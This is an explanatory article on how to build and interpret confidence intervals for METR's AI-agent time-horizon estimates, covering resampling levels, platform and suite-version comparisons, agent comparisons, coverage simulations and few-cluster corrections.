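A confidence interval describes how much a result would vary if someone repeated the study, so its width depends on what the repeat would change. METR's bootstrap redraws families, tasks and runs, so its intervals describe how much results would vary with an entirely new task suite. A reader who wants to know whether a software change altered the scores, or whether one agent beats another, needs a different interval.

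### Fixed and random levels

Statisticians call a level random if a repeat of the evaluation would use new units at that level, and fixed if it would use the same ones. Someone who reruns an evaluation keeps the families and tasks, so only the runs are random. Someone who writes more crosswords and data-conversion exercises keeps the families but changes the tasks, so both tasks and runs are random. The next table shows the effect of these choices on the invented suite of 80 families, with three tasks per family and eight runs per task. The last column assumes that all tasks take people equally long and that the slope is 0.8.

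| Question | Fixed | Random | Standard error of the success rate | 95% interval for the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How would the agent do on these same tasks? | Families, tasks | Runs | 0.006 | 8% either way |
| How would it do on new tasks from these families? | Families | Tasks, runs | 0.017 | 23% either way |
| How would it do on new families? | None | Families, tasks, runs | 0.032 | A factor of 1.5 either way |

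The first row is for the agent's long-run average on these tasks. Two complete evaluations would differ from each other by more than one differs from that average, because chance affects both, so the 8% becomes about 12%.

To get each interval, the analyst resamples units at the highest random level and keeps all the data within each one. With few units at that level, the bootstrap understates the variation, and drawing one fewer unit corrects this. For a rerun, that means drawing seven runs per task instead of eight. Resampling fails for new tasks from a family with only one task, because it always returns that task. A hierarchical model can still give an interval by assuming that tasks in that family vary as much as tasks in larger families.

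Rerunning the same tasks would change the measured success rate little near GPT-5's time horizon, where METR found that only about a third of tasks had both successful and failed runs. With six runs per task, the standard error from rerunning the same tasks would be at most about 28% of the standard error from drawing new ones, even if the tasks were independent.

The table leaves out some sources of uncertainty. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks, a difference that resampling families of software tasks can't reveal. Using a different convention to measure how long tasks take humans could also change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

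### Moving from Vivaria to Inspect

The table gives the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals, for the five models that METR ran on both platforms. All runs used the first suite.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change | Significant difference in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2 to 18.1) | 6.0 (2.8 to 12.4) | −35% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29 to 94) | 59 (27 to 114) | +5% | No |
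| o3 | 94 (49 to 171) | 78 (39 to 150) | −17% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56 to 247) | 164 (71 to 437) | +34% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104 to 1,285) | 270 (106 to 1,258) | −7% | No |

All the Inspect estimates lie well inside the Vivaria intervals, but that is weak evidence that the platforms are equivalent, because the intervals allow for variation from drawing new families and tasks, whereas both platforms ran the same ones. METR notes that its bootstraps "over-estimate the run-level variance". In the 80-family suite, a difference of three percentage points between platforms would be 3.3 standard errors if only the runs vary, but 0.7 if families, tasks and runs were resampled separately for each platform.

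METR instead used a paired t-test, which subtracts each task's success rate on one platform from its rate on the other and tests whether the average difference is zero. Suppose an agent's success rates on four tasks are 100%, 75%, 50% and 0% on Vivaria, and 100%, 50%, 25% and 0% on Inspect. The average difference is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 7 points. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 30 points, because the tasks range from trivial to impossible. Pairing removes the effect of that range, since a task that is impossible on both platforms has a difference of zero.

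Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed twice as much as o3's, but the t-test showed a significant difference only for o3. The t-test compares average scores over the whole suite, while a strong agent's horizon depends on a few long tasks. Different results on those tasks can therefore change the horizon a lot and the average very little.

An analyst can use a permutation test to check directly whether the two platforms' horizons differ. For each task family, the analyst randomly swaps or keeps the two platforms' results, then refits both curves and records the ratio of the horizons. The p-value is the share of shuffled ratios, over thousands of repetitions, that are at least as far from 1 as the observed ratio. Swapping whole families also allows for a platform fault that affects related tasks together, which a t-test on individual tasks ignores.

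METR also compared the platforms task by task, averaging over the five models. Vivaria gave the higher score on 51 tasks and Inspect on 31. If the tasks were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. METR thinks GPT-4o and o3 probably account for the imbalance. Only three tasks showed a significant difference on their own, while chance alone would produce about four, which is 5% of the 82 tasks with any difference.

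A paired t-test over tasks treats the tasks as a sample, so a significant result suggests that the difference would also appear on similar tasks. The platform effect was probably real on the first suite's tasks, but it nearly vanished on the newer suite, so it is a poor predictor of the effect on other tasks.

### Changing most of the runs but few of the tasks

When METR updated the suite in January 2026, it kept 155 of the 170 original tasks, 102 of them unchanged. METR gives estimates from both versions for seven models.

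| Model | First suite (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
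| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

Six of the seven new estimates lie inside the old intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower bound of 4.0 minutes. But METR points out that the old intervals describe how much the estimates would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the tasks were unchanged, so the estimates should have moved less than those intervals allow.

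The overlap between the suites gives a rough idea of the correlation between the two estimates. If all tasks counted equally and the 155 kept tasks were fully shared, the correlation would be 155/√(170 × 228), or 0.79. Counting only the 102 unrevised tasks as shared gives 0.52. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 1.6 standard errors if the suites are treated as unrelated, by 2.3 at a correlation of 0.52, and by 3.5 at 0.79. This was the largest of seven changes, so it was likely to look unusual, but the overlap makes chance a much less convincing explanation.

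The pattern also suggests something other than chance. The estimates for both versions of GPT-4 fell and those for all five newer models rose, whereas a suite that happened to contain easier or harder tasks would tend to move every estimate in the same direction. METR describes a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

The narrower interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore for a slightly different quantity. It describes how the estimate would vary if the measurement were repeated with tasks like those in version 1.1. Neither interval accounts for METR changing which tasks it includes in the suite.

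### Comparing two agents

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the choice of tasks affects both of their results. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' success rates across tasks. They argue that errors in the horizon estimates are also highly correlated, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks lengthens every model's estimated horizon.

Suppose each of two agents has a 95% interval that extends by a factor of 2 in both directions. If the errors in their log horizons have a correlation of r, the interval for the ratio of their horizons extends by a factor of

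2^√(2 × (1 − r))

| Correlation of errors | Interval for the ratio extends by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 |
| 0.38 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 |

When one agent's estimated horizon is twice another's and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.7, the interval for the ratio runs from 1.2 to 3.4, so the first agent is clearly ahead. If the analyst resamples each agent separately, the interval from the same data runs from 0.75 to 5.3, and it seems unclear which agent is better.

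The right correlation is uncertain. The 0.73 figure is probably too high, because it partly reflects that every model does better on short tasks than on long ones, which the regression already accounts for. The correlation of 0.38 after removing the effect of length may be too low, because it includes chance variation between runs and covers pairs of models with very different abilities. METR says that error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" than those for single models, which by the formula requires a correlation somewhat above 0.5.

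METR computes each model's interval separately (METR, 2026), so the error bars on its chart contain no information about the correlation between two models' estimates. Two models whose bars don't overlap almost certainly differ on this kind of task, but the reader can't conclude much from bars that do overlap. If each bar extends by a factor of 2 in each direction, the bars overlap until one horizon is four times the other, yet a ratio of 1.7 is enough for significance when the correlation is 0.7.

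Readers can properly compare two agents' time horizons using METR's published data. In each of thousands of draws, they sample one set of task families, apply it to both agents, fit both curves and record the ratio of the horizons. The middle 95% of these ratios is the interval. The agents' horizons differ significantly if the interval excludes 1.

The choice of interval matters for METR's (2026) test of whether models do better in the coding software their own developers supply than in METR's general-purpose scaffolds. In 50.7% of bootstrap samples, Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code beat the same model in ReAct, a simple loop of actions. In 14.5% of samples, GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex beat GPT-5 in Triframe, which generates several possible actions and takes the highest-rated one. METR concluded that neither difference was significant.

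METR doesn't report whether the two scaffolds shared each draw of tasks. If they did, its conclusion holds. If METR drew tasks separately for each scaffold and the errors have a correlation of 0.7, shared draws would lower the 14.5% to about 3%, which is close to significant evidence that Codex is worse. The correlation could easily be higher, since both scaffolds run the same model on the same tasks. The result for Claude Code would stay near 50% either way.

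### Whether the intervals are too wide to be useful

Critics of METR's chart have complained that its intervals are too wide to separate models that obviously differ, such as GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), whose intervals overlap. A METR researcher replied that the intervals are wide largely because of uncertainty about the task suite, and that differences between models are generally significant.

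The reply holds for the critics' example. On the first suite, METR estimated horizons of 5.4 minutes for that version of GPT-4 and 18.2 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a ratio of 3.4. If each model's interval extends a factor of 2 on either side of its estimate, the interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 9.0 with uncorrelated errors and from 2.0 to 5.8 with a correlation of 0.7. Both ranges are above 1, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet is ahead even though the two models' error bars overlap.

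The critics' case is stronger for recent models. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 1.5 times GPT-5's, but even at a correlation of 0.7, the published intervals imply that the true ratio could be from 0.9 to 2.6. Each end of that range differs from the estimate by a factor of about 1.7. If the doubling time is 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023, that factor corresponds to about three and a half months of progress, and companies often release models closer together than that. METR says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Its researcher also agreed with the critics that the suite has too few long tasks.

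Comparing many models at once will also make some differences look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of simulations, although each test had a false-positive rate of 5%. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. On real answers from six small models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards.

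The 14 models in METR's version 1.1 table of January 2026 form 91 pairs. Most pairs differ so much that correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't matter, but a reader who scans the chart for neighbouring models that differ should make the correction. A reader who decided in advance to compare one new model with one older model doesn't need to.

### How fast the trend is

Shared errors also matter for the doubling time. Suppose METR tests two models released two years apart and estimates horizons of 10 minutes and 160 minutes. That is four doublings, or one every six months. If each horizon is uncertain by a factor of 2, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 135 to 282 days if the errors are unrelated, and 153 to 226 days if their correlation is 0.7. Redrawing the task families separately for each model gives the wider interval whatever the true correlation is.

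Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240. They are more confident in this trend than in any single horizon because models share errors. But these errors are probably less correlated between models with very different horizons. GPT-4's horizon depends mainly on tasks that take people a few minutes, and GPT-5's on tasks that take several hours, so a few unusually hard long tasks would shorten only GPT-5's. The update to version 1.1 shows this weaker correlation, since GPT-4's horizon fell while GPT-5's rose, and the trend became steeper.

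METR's estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but a doubling time about 21% shorter means 26% more doublings a year. The new estimate is barely inside the old interval, which was calculated as if all the tasks were new, so the change is larger than the overlap suggests. Part of the change may come from the different set of models, because METR re-estimated only some of them. Fitting both trends to the same models would show how much is due to the task suite.

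Whether to treat the models as fixed or random depends on the purpose. If a reader wants to know how fast these particular models improved, the models are fixed, and the analyst should redraw only the families. A forecaster treats the models as a sample of what companies could have released, and has to redraw them too. Kwa and colleagues redrew the models in a sensitivity analysis, alongside separate bootstraps of tasks and runs. They have little confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 alone because it rests on only seven frontier models.

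For a forecast, the analyst should redraw task families and models in the same bootstrap sample, using the same families for every model drawn. Drawing models one at a time still assumes that their distances from the trend line are independent. Successive models from one company may share training methods that put them all above or all below the line, and there are too few companies at the frontier to estimate well how much this widens the interval.

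## Testing whether the intervals can be trusted

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The share of studies in which it does is called its coverage. A single study can't measure coverage, because nobody knows the agent's true horizon. In a simulation, the analyst sets the true horizon and can count how many of the simulated studies produce an interval that contains it.

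Coverage drops quickly when the reported standard error is too small. The next table shows the coverage implied by the standard errors from the invented 80-family suite, assuming the estimate's errors are normally distributed.

| What the analyst draws | Reported error / true error | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within each task | 0.19 | 28% |
| Any of the 1,920 runs | 0.32 | 46% |
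| Tasks with all their runs | 0.72 | 84% |
| Whole families | 0.99 | 95% |
| Families, then tasks, then runs | 1.10 | 97% |

### Simulating the whole evaluation

These figures come from a formula for an average success rate. A time horizon also depends on the lengths of the tasks, the family weights and the shape of the curve, so the analyst has to simulate the suite itself:

1. Keep the suite's real list of tasks, with their human times, family labels and numbers of runs.
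2. Choose a true horizon, a slope, and the spreads of the family and task effects. Estimates from the agent's own data are a reasonable start.
3. Draw one effect for each family and one for each task.
4. Calculate each task's success probability from the testlet formula, and toss a coin with that probability for each run.
5. Fit the curve and build the interval exactly as for real data, including the weights and any rule for flat curves.
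6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a thousand times, and count how often the interval contains the true horizon.

The true horizon in the last step is the marginal one, which the analyst calculates once by averaging the success curve over the effects. Using the typical horizon, which is longer at 80% success, would make a good 80% interval seem unreliable. If the interval is meant to describe only a rerun of the same tasks, the analyst should draw the effects once and repeat only the coin tosses.

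With 1,000 repeats, the measured coverage has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so a result between about 93.6% and 96.4% is consistent with true coverage of 95%. With 500 bootstrap resamples per repeat, the test requires half a million fits.

If coverage is too low, the analyst should check on which side the intervals miss. If the misses are split evenly, the interval is too narrow, and resampling whole task families or correcting for few clusters may fix it. Misses mostly on one side suggest a biased estimate. A bias of half a standard error lowers coverage from 95% to 92%, and a bias of one standard error lowers it to 83%. Changing the curve or the weights is better than widening the interval, which would hide the bias.

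Coverage can also be too high. An interval with no upper limit contains every horizon above its lower limit, so a method that often produces such intervals will have high coverage but be of little use. Analysts should therefore report the share of intervals with no upper limit and the typical width, and if two methods have similar coverage, choose the one with narrower intervals.

The analyst should repeat the simulation with different spreads and horizons, because the original values were guesses. The same suite could give good intervals for an agent with a 10-minute horizon and poor ones for an agent with a 12-hour horizon. Simulated runs of the same task should also agree about as often as real ones do. If they agree much less, the simulated tasks vary too little and the measured coverage is too high.

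### A simulation with clustered questions

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured coverage for average scores on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They built intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds changed the measured coverage by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

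With 100 independent questions, the textbook 95% interval (the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval also contained it less than 95% of the time on small samples. The Wilson interval, an alternative formula for proportions, and a simple Bayesian interval did well at every sample size.

To simulate clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues gave each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate. A larger value of the parameter d kept the cluster rates closer to the overall rate, and the correlation between two questions in the same cluster was 1/(1 + d). They drew d from a distribution with a median of 0.69, so the median correlation was 0.59. This is close to the 0.54 implied by Miller's results on DROP, so the simulated correlation within clusters was strong but not unrealistic.

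In a comparison of methods that ignored the clusters with methods that allowed for them, only the Bayesian model with a term for clusters kept its stated coverage at every sample size. Even the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends gave the wrong coverage at small sample sizes.

The Bayesian model had a large advantage because its assumptions matched the process that generated the data. When the true values come from the model's prior, a correctly calculated 95% Bayesian interval has 95% coverage on average at any sample size, so the headline result was almost guaranteed.

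Their checks with mismatched priors are better evidence. They drew the true success rates from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%, or fixed them at 50%, 80% or 95%, while the model assumed all rates were equally likely. The clustered Bayesian interval's actual coverage stayed close to its stated coverage. But the cluster rates still followed a beta distribution, as the model assumed, so these checks don't show what happens when a few families are far more alike than the rest.

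The study also doesn't estimate a time horizon. It has at most 100 questions and no task lengths, and it estimates an average instead of the point where a curve crosses 50%. Its results are good reason to distrust clustered standard errors on small suites. Testing whether a Bayesian horizon interval has the right coverage on METR's suite would require a separate simulation, with data from a process that differs from the fitted model.

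### Few families near the horizon

Cluster-robust standard errors estimate the variance from one total per family, so the estimate is poor when there are few families. The residuals are also too small, because the curve is fitted to the same data. Both problems shrink as the number of families grows.

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, found that standard tests reject true hypotheses too often when there are five to thirty clusters. An interval misses the true value whenever the matching test rejects it, so the interval's coverage is one minus the test's rejection rate. The last column uses a jackknife correction, which estimates the variance by leaving out one cluster at a time.

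| Clusters | Coverage with the usual clustered errors | Coverage with the jackknife correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 86% |
| 10 | 88% | 91% |
| 20 | 92% | 93% |
| 30 | 93% | 94% |

Clusters of unequal size make the problem worse. With ten clusters, coverage was about 88% when they were the same size, but 82% when half had 10 observations and half had 50. Resampling whole clusters didn't remove the problem either, so Cameron and colleagues proposed the wild cluster bootstrap.

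Cameron and Miller (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that the "few clusters" problem can occur even with many clusters. For METR's suite, the relevant count is how many of the 79 families have tasks near the agent's horizon.

For the strongest agents, those are mostly the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so there are at most 31 such families. METR's announcement of version 1.1 doesn't give the exact number, but anyone can count it from the labels in METR's public data. Five of the tasks are from RE-Bench and seem to be separate families. The other 26 are from HCAST, where families average about 2.3 tasks. If the long HCAST tasks were grouped that closely, there would be about 16 families in total. The true number is probably between 16 and 31, since a family can mix short and long tasks. If horizons behaved like the simulated regressions, coverage would be around 91% to 93%.

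Uneven families reduce the number further. Econometricians calculate an effective number of clusters:

effective number = (Σ c)² / Σ c²

Here c is each family's contribution to the variance of the estimate. If all families contribute equally, the formula gives the actual number of families. Suppose that 31 long tasks come from 20 families: one family of eight tasks, two of three tasks and 17 single tasks. If the correlation within families is 0.3, the effective number depends on the weights:

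| Weight per task | Effective number of families |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 1/√n | 17 |
| 1/n | 19 |

With equal task weights, the family of eight tasks contributes nearly half of the variance, so the interval would be about as unreliable as one from four or five families. Square-root weights avoid most of this problem, which is another argument for METR's rule.

A simple partial correction is to replace 1.96 with the matching value from the t distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of families. With 31 families, the value is 2.04 and the interval barely changes. With 10 families, it is 2.26, so an interval that extended by a factor of 2 in each direction would extend by a factor of 2.2.

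### Leaving out one family at a time

Simulation depends on the analyst's assumptions about how families differ, but an analyst can also use the real data by leaving out a family and predicting its results. METR did this in March 2026 to compare its standard curve with the alternatives. For each agent and family, it fitted the curve without that agent's runs on that family, then predicted the agent's success rate on each task in the family. It scored the predictions by squared error and log-likelihood, and weighted the families by the square root of their size.

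Holding out single tasks would have been a weaker test, because a flexible curve could score well by fitting the quirks of task families already in its training data. That score would be little evidence of how well the curve would do on a new kind of task.

The curve with one slope for all agents made the best predictions on both measures. METR first pulled each agent's slope towards the average, and found that predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger. It concluded that the benefit of estimating a separate slope for each agent does not justify the added noise. Most of the other logistic curves did nearly as well, as did LOESS and a Weibull curve from survival analysis.

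The choice of slope matters for the newest agents. METR's figures imply a 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 8 hours 20 minutes with the common slope and 12 hours with its own slope. The 80% horizon is about 96 minutes with the common slope but only about 70 with its own.

The score covers all task lengths, and most tasks are far from any one agent's horizon, so a curve could score best overall and still be wrong where it crosses 50%. METR removed only one agent's runs at a time, so the other agents' results on the held-out family still helped to set the common slope. This leakage is probably small, because the slope is a single number estimated from about twenty agents. Since every curve made predictions for the same families, an analyst could resample the families' scores to check whether the common slope's advantage is more than chance.

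The same method can test a hierarchical model's intervals on real data. The analyst leaves out each family in turn, uses the model to compute a 95% interval for the agent's success rate on that family, and counts how many of the 79 intervals contain the observed rate. If the intervals are sound, about 75 should contain it, and eight or more misses would happen only about 4% of the time.

The refits also show how much each family affects the horizon. In the example with 20 families, each with two two-hour tasks, leaving out a family that the agent solved lowers the horizon from 120 minutes to 105. Leaving out a family that it failed raises the horizon to 137 minutes, and leaving out a mixed family doesn't change it.

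These changes give the jackknife standard error, where G is the number of families and h₍g₎ is the horizon without family g:

SE(log h) = √[ (G − 1)/G × Σ (log h₍g₎ − average)² ]

In the example, the standard error is 0.48, slightly above the 0.47 from the cluster-robust formula. The 95% interval, based on the t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, runs from 44 minutes to about 5 hours 30 minutes, compared with 48 minutes to 5 hours for the cluster-robust interval.

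Leaving out one family at a time takes 79 fits per agent for METR's suite. The result depends on how tasks are labeled. If each RE-Bench task is its own family, removing them one at a time would show five smaller changes in Opus 4.6's horizon instead of the large drop that came from removing all the public tasks together. It is therefore also useful to leave out groups of families that might share a skill. A histogram of the bootstrapped horizons can help decide what to leave out, because two separate peaks usually mean that the result depends on whether one particular family was drawn.

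### What resampling can't repair

A bootstrap only resamples the tasks that METR wrote. All of them are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others, as one of the original paper's main authors points out in METR's January list of limitations. No resample includes a task that requires working with a colleague, so the interval doesn't reflect how well the agent would do on such tasks. Missing kinds of task matter more at high success rates. He estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, because a smaller set could easily miss the kind of task the agent fails.

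Every resample also uses the same human times, including the wrong ones. METR thinks the times for most of its longest tasks are probably overestimates, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Its SIMEX correction for this noise lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%. If that correction is right, an interval extending by a factor of 2 in each direction would contain the true horizon only 76% of the time, and one extending by a factor of 3 would do so 87% of the time. METR is very unsure how large the reduction should be, and can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

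METR's treatment of failed human attempts pushes in the opposite direction. METR ignores them when it sets a task's length, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Treating a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours would increase the recorded lengths, and therefore the horizons. The analyst can include both kinds of error in the coverage simulation by generating the runs from the true times and fitting the curve to distorted ones. This measures how much the errors affect coverage, but it doesn't show which direction the real errors go.

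Resampling also can't correct for the families not being a random sample of any population of work. METR needs tasks that software can grade automatically, and AI companies train their models on such tasks, so agents may do better on METR's suite than on ordinary work. The assumption that longer tasks are harder may also fail elsewhere. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, didn't correlate with a model's success rate. The METR author writes that he still doesn't know why. Applying a horizon interval to other work therefore requires evidence from that work.

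### A checklist for a published interval

1. Find out what the analyst redrew. If it was only runs, the interval applies only to the same tasks.
2. Count the families with tasks near the horizon, for example within a factor of four. With fewer than about 30, look for a correction for few clusters. With fewer than 10, treat the interval as a rough guide.
3. Compare the upper end with the longest task. The shape of the curve determines any figure beyond it.
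4. Check how the analyst handled resamples in which the curve never fell to 50%. Dropping them makes the upper end too low.
5. Ask which family, or group of related families, changes the horizon most when removed.
6. Check how many of the long tasks have measured human times.
7. Look for a coverage simulation on the suite's own structure, with tasks that vary as much as the real ones.
8. For a comparison of two agents, check that both used the same resampled families.
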